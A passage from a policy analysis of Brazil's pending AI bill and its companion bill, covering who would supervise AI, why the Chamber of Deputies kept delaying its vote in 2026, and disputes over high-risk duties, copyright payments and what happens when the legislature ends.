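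Palma still wants the regulators to coordinate. In her model, ANPD writes the common rules and steps in where no regulator exists, but has no hierarchical authority over the others. She proposes joint decisions, a shared agenda for new rules and a procedure for settling disputes. This would be slower than an order from ANPD, but would make better use of the people who already know how to inspect a bank or a hospital.

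Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed giving employers' confederations three seats in the SIA so that it could draw on their knowledge of the market. Gomes refused because he saw the SIA as a way to coordinate public bodies, not to represent interests. The companion bill offers business a place on the CRIA alongside civil society and people affected by AI, but only in an advisory role. The industry federation FIEMG wants clear rules, which would have to settle which regulator is in charge, but this demand does not by itself favour ANPD or the sectoral authorities.

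Sectoral authorities would gain from both bills. Article 45 of the AI bill gives the SIA the aim of "valu[ing] and reinforc[ing]" their powers, and the companion bill would remove ANPD's power to audit in their fields. Article 12 of the companion bill would also let them require a qualified professional to take technical responsibility for a high-risk system before a company releases it.

### The case for ministers

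In their memorandum, the ministers argue that the state must encourage AI for economic development, inclusion and sovereignty while curbing its excesses. It must therefore coordinate the bodies that promote the technology with those that regulate it. Elected governments can be voted out and, unlike data protection regulators, have a mandate to decide how much Brazil should invest in domestic AI and how to help workers who lose their jobs.

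This is a good argument for a council that coordinates policy, but a less convincing one for placing the council above the regulators. Federal ministries buy and use AI, and under Article 5, ANPD would monitor whether federal bodies meet transparency standards for high-risk applications. ANPD would therefore be checking some of the ministries that approve its guidelines, while ANPD's head would hold one of up to six council seats.

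The CBIA's formal powers are limited, however. Under the companion bill, it cannot decide individual cases, cancel a fine or add a high-risk use by itself. Its influence could matter most under Article 9, which lets regulators relax or waive companies' obligations "observing the CBIA's guidelines". A government that wants to attract investment could press for generous exemptions under that article without changing the high-risk list.

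The council could also be useful when regulators disagree. Both bills rely on regulators consulting each other and making voluntary agreements, but only the companion bill gives a body above them the task of guiding how to coordinate sectoral powers. Congress could keep that function and leave exemptions to the regulators. That would preserve more of ANPD's independence without giving it authority over the Central Bank or Anvisa.

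CGI.br, which brings together government, business, academics and civil society, welcomed the collaborative design of both bills and asked for a seat on the CRIA, citing its research, public events and training courses. It did not choose between ANPD and the council of ministers as the AI supervisor.

None of these models solves the staff shortage. Sectoral authorities can share the work, but ANPD would still have to write the general rules and supervise every field without its own regulator. Some of its deadlines would be short. The AI bill's first provisions would apply after 180 days, less than a third of the average time ANPD last reported for a single sanction case.

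### The PBIA in the companion bill

Neither the companion bill nor the ministers' memorandum mentions the PBIA. The bill refers to a "national AI policy" and says that the SIA will include the bodies that implement it, but leaves them to be named in a later regulation. It does not assign the plan to MCTI, the CBIA or anyone else. The ministers for management, communication and justice signed the memorandum, but the science minister, whose ministry coordinates the plan, did not.

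Some of the subject matter overlaps with Axis 5 of the PBIA. The CBIA would coordinate policies that promote statistics and studies on AI, which is the work of OBIA, the AI observatory under that axis. CGI.br cites its role in running OBIA as one of its qualifications for the CRIA. Article 3 also allows federal bodies to support infrastructure for evaluating the safety and transparency of AI models, a description that would fit the national centre planned under the same axis. But the article only permits this support, without providing money or setting a deadline.

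## Why the Chamber of Deputies kept postponing its vote

On 23 November 2026, *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (Leitão, 2026) described the AI bill as stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, twenty months after it arrived there. The Senate had taken nineteen months from Pacheco's proposal to the final vote.

The Speaker, Hugo Motta, gave two reasons for the delay in June 2026: the rapporteur had not finished his report, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate before deputies voted. The election campaign then took up much of the year. Leitão, a political columnist, also blames deputies allied with technology companies, but that claim is harder to establish.

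### The special committee

On 4 April 2025, Motta ordered the creation of a special committee, as Congresso em Foco (2025) reported. Such a committee replaces the several permanent committees that would otherwise each examine the bill. The Speaker's order, Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025), provides for 33 full members, plus one seat that rotates among parties not otherwise represented.

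In May, Motta chose Luísa Canziani of the PSD as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas as rapporteur. Such committees usually last 40 plenary sessions, Congresso em Foco (2025) noted, but the Chamber can extend them.

The committee's work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), had three stages: hearings and seminars, writing the report, and a debate and decision in committee. The hearings ran on schedule, with twelve between 20 May and 30 September 2025, and the committee held a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November. The deputy Luizianne Lins opened the seminar by explaining how bills move through the Chamber, according to *Informação Técnica*, a summary by Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants.

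The delay came in the second stage. More than six months after the Fortaleza seminar, Ribeiro was still writing.

Data Privacy Brasil (2025) studied which topics dominated the hearings and which new ones emerged. It covered the sessions with outside speakers, starting with the second hearing. The study is a useful record of what deputies heard in public, but it can't measure influence, because a company or campaign group may get more from one meeting with the rapporteur than from several appearances at hearings. A better test of influence would be to compare the speakers' requests with Ribeiro's text, once there is one. Data Privacy Brasil also had a stake in the outcome, having sent the committee its own proposals for a stronger ANPD.

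### Waiting for the Senate

A vote seemed close in early June 2026. On 7 June, *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI among the week's main items in Congress. Two days later, Motta ruled out a vote that week. He said Ribeiro's report was still being prepared, according to *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (O Dia, 2026). Deputies therefore had no finished Chamber text to compare with the Senate's. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that progress would also depend on prior dialogue with the Senate.

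Motta's second condition makes sense because senators would have the final say on any changes deputies made. They could accept some and reject others, but could not write new ones. Without a deal, deputies could spend months negotiating changes that senators then removed. Motta's wish for an agreement also suggests he expected deputies to change the Senate's text.

The government's companion bill complicates the timing. Bills from the president start in the Chamber, so the companion bill still needs a full Senate review after deputies approve it, while the AI bill has already been through the Senate once. If the two bills moved separately, companies could face duties before Brazil had settled who enforces them. Deputies could avoid this by adding the companion bill's provisions to Ribeiro's substitute text. But they would have to show that those provisions came from the president, or the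 objection about defect of initiative could return.

### The election and after

By mid-July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections, Startupi reported. On 18 July, Correio Braziliense (2026) listed AI among the subjects still pending in Congress, along with farmers' debts, fuel, strategic minerals and the revenue limit for the smallest businesses. The Senate planned two voting periods totalling nine days after the winter recess, and the Chamber was to match them so that both houses could vote on the same bills. Congress also had 57 presidential vetoes to consider. Senate president Davi Alcolumbre had not published a final list of bills because party leaders still had to agree on it.

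Ribeiro kept working on the subject during the campaign. In late August he argued that Brazil must not miss its chance in the new digital economy, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The bill was still under discussion in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

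The Senate had gone through a similar pause. Its committee put off a vote on 9 July 2024, after Senator Marcos Rogério asked for a delay, and returned to the bill in late November, after that year's municipal elections. The committee requested urgent treatment the same day it approved the text, according to the Senado Federal record, and the full Senate voted five days later. The last steps can therefore be quick once party leaders agree. But Gomes had presented a full substitute text before the 2024 pause, so senators knew what they were negotiating over, whereas Ribeiro had not finished his when the Chamber's pause began.

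After the elections, Ribeiro took part in events on AI governance and cybersecurity in Brasília on 25 November, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo Ribeiro debate governança da inteligência artificial e cibersegurança durante fórum* (2026). On 3 December he joined a panel on the legal aspects of AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (PB Agora, *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global*, 2026).

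### How much did technology companies matter?

Leitão writes that the government has identified a "big tech caucus" in Congress whose mission is to delay the AI bill and PL 4.675/2025, a government bill that would create a unit within Cade, Brazil's competition authority, to supervise very large digital companies. In his account, the companies want to postpone the AI vote as long as possible. If they can no longer stop it, they want to remove the bill's substance and leave risk classification and copyright to later regulation.

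His detailed evidence concerns the competition bill. Two industry associations, Conselho Digital and Alai, gave deputies letters and other material asking them not to vote on it. Nikolas Ferreira, a deputy from the opposition Liberal Party, said the bill would open the way to censorship and celebrated when it came off the agenda. Twenty Republican members of the US Congress asked the White House to make the bill a priority in trade talks with Brazil. Deputies postponed the vote again on 24 November, and the bill's rapporteur then expected it to take place the following week, according to Altoé (2026), in *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*.

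The same companies have an obvious interest in the AI bill, so similar lobbying is plausible, but Leitão cites no comparable letter, meeting or withdrawn vote for it. Motta's explanation is enough to account for the June postponement, though lobbying could be one reason an agreement was so hard to reach.

The censorship argument is also weaker against the AI bill, since the opposition had already won concessions in the Senate on online content. Deputies worried about free expression would have more reason to keep those concessions than to block the bill.

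### Duties for high-risk systems

At the Lisbon Forum in early June 2026, Ribeiro called for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase suggests a law that can adapt to new technology without a new vote in Congress each time. The Senate's text already allows some of this, since regulators can add uses to the high-risk list.

More flexibility could help both sides by letting regulators drop duties that prove useless and respond sooner to new dangers. But a law that leaves its main duties to later rules protects nobody until a regulator writes them, and ANPD has been slow to finish its existing agenda. This is close to what Leitão says the technology companies want. The protection Ribeiro's text offers therefore depends mainly on which duties would bind companies even if no regulator acted.

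Businesses mainly want predictable and affordable rules. In August, Macario (2026) reported in *Especialistas defendem equilíbrio na regulação da IA no Brasil* that speakers at Febraban Tech, the banking industry's technology event, asked for a balance between innovation, legal certainty, data protection and risk management. An open high-risk list reduces legal certainty, because a company may launch a product under light duties and face heavier ones later.

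Supporters of the Senate's text can reply that most AI systems fall outside the high-risk category, and that the companion bill would require consultation and a transition period before regulators add a use to that category. These safeguards address much of the complaint about surprise additions, but less of the complaint about cost.

Civil society groups have a strong reason to resist a shorter list, because people would lose their rights to an explanation and human review for any use that deputies removed. Simplifying paperwork for small companies would be a better way to cut costs because it would preserve those rights.

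### Payment for training material

The Senate's text would require developers to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used to build an AI system, and to pay for that material. Authors, artists and publishers could refuse permission for such use. Research institutions, libraries, museums and similar bodies would have an exception for non-commercial work.

Developers can object that a large model learns from so many texts and images that they cannot negotiate with every owner. The bill addresses this by letting owners negotiate collectively, much as musicians do when radio stations play their songs. Payments would also take account of the developer's size, which should keep small firms from having to pay as much as multinationals.

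A harder objection is that Brazilian courts may struggle to apply a duty to pay for copying when a company trains its model abroad, even if it sells the model in Brazil. The law could then cost Brazilian developers more than their foreign competitors. The duty to publish a summary would be easier to enforce, because regulators could demand it from any company that offers its system in Brazil. The summary would also give owners evidence to use in negotiations. These are good reasons to keep the disclosure rule even if deputies weaken the payment rule.

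At a debate in August 2026, experts and government representatives wanted AI rules to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). That aim does not settle who pays or how much. If Congress leaves those questions to a later regulation, delay favours developers over authors, because developers can keep training without the new duty to pay until the regulation appears.

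### Incentives for data centres

Ribeiro wanted Congress to prioritise a separate bill that encourages investment in data centres, but he ruled out adding the incentives to the AI bill (Sobreira, 17 June 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*).

Combining incentives with the AI bill might win over deputies who see it only as a burden on business. Incentives would also fit the bill's official title, which covers the promotion of AI as well as its ethical use, and the PBIA, which spends far more on computing infrastructure than on regulation.

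Ribeiro's choice to keep the bills separate is still safer. If the incentives are tax breaks, Brazil's constitution requires a specific law that deals only with such benefits or with the tax concerned. Combining the bills would also add a dispute over public revenue to an already slow negotiation. With separate bills, deputies who want both can vote for both, and opponents of tax breaks could still support the AI rules.

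The government has concentrated on institutions, through the companion bill, and on competition, through the bill on large digital companies. By November the competition bill had reached the Chamber's voting agenda, while the AI bill remained stalled.

### Smaller AI bills

Without waiting for Ribeiro, the Chamber's science committee approved a bill in June 2026 on the rights of consumers who deal with AI. The bill covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits to combat algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

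The same committee approved PL 6706/25, which would apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. Brazil's data protection law already covers personal data whatever technology a company uses to process it, so part of this bill may only confirm existing law. Senado Notícias also named two 2026 bills in Congress, one on using AI to monitor men who attack women and another on AI governance in the public sector.

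Smaller bills may be easier to pass and could protect people sooner, but they could also produce conflicting rules. Suppose a shop's software refuses a customer credit and also rejects a job applicant. The consumer bill might give the customer a right to human review whatever the system's risk level, while the applicant's right under the AI bill would depend on whether the system was classified as high-risk. The shop might also have to prepare different audits for different authorities.

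Committee approval does not make any of these bills law, so for now the conflict is only a risk. Ribeiro could reduce it by including the bills' useful parts in his own text. But some fragmentation has come from outside Congress. Startupi noted that companies had to adapt to the electoral court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign while the general AI bill was still pending.

### What happens when the legislature ends

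Congress normally sits until 22 December, and the current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. The rules allow a vote before then. If deputies approve a request for urgency, the bill can go to the plenary without a committee vote, and the rapporteur can present his opinion there. The deputies would still need a finished text and, if Motta keeps to his June condition, a deal with the Senate.

The AI bill will not lapse if the deputies run out of time to vote on it before the legislature ends. The Chamber archives many unfinished bills at that point, but its standing rules exempt those that came from the Senate, as the AI bill did, or from the executive, as its companion bill did. Bills proposed by deputies have less protection, and some of the smaller AI bills could lapse.

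The special committee ends with the legislature. The next Speaker, whom deputies elect in February, could create another committee, with the same rapporteur or a new one, or seek a direct vote in the plenary. The hearings would remain on record, but a new rapporteur would not have to follow Ribeiro's draft.

The Senate will change too, because voters filled two-thirds of its seats in October 2026, including those Pacheco and Gomes had won in 2018. Any understanding Motta reached with the outgoing senators might not hold with their successors, who would decide whether to accept the Chamber's changes.
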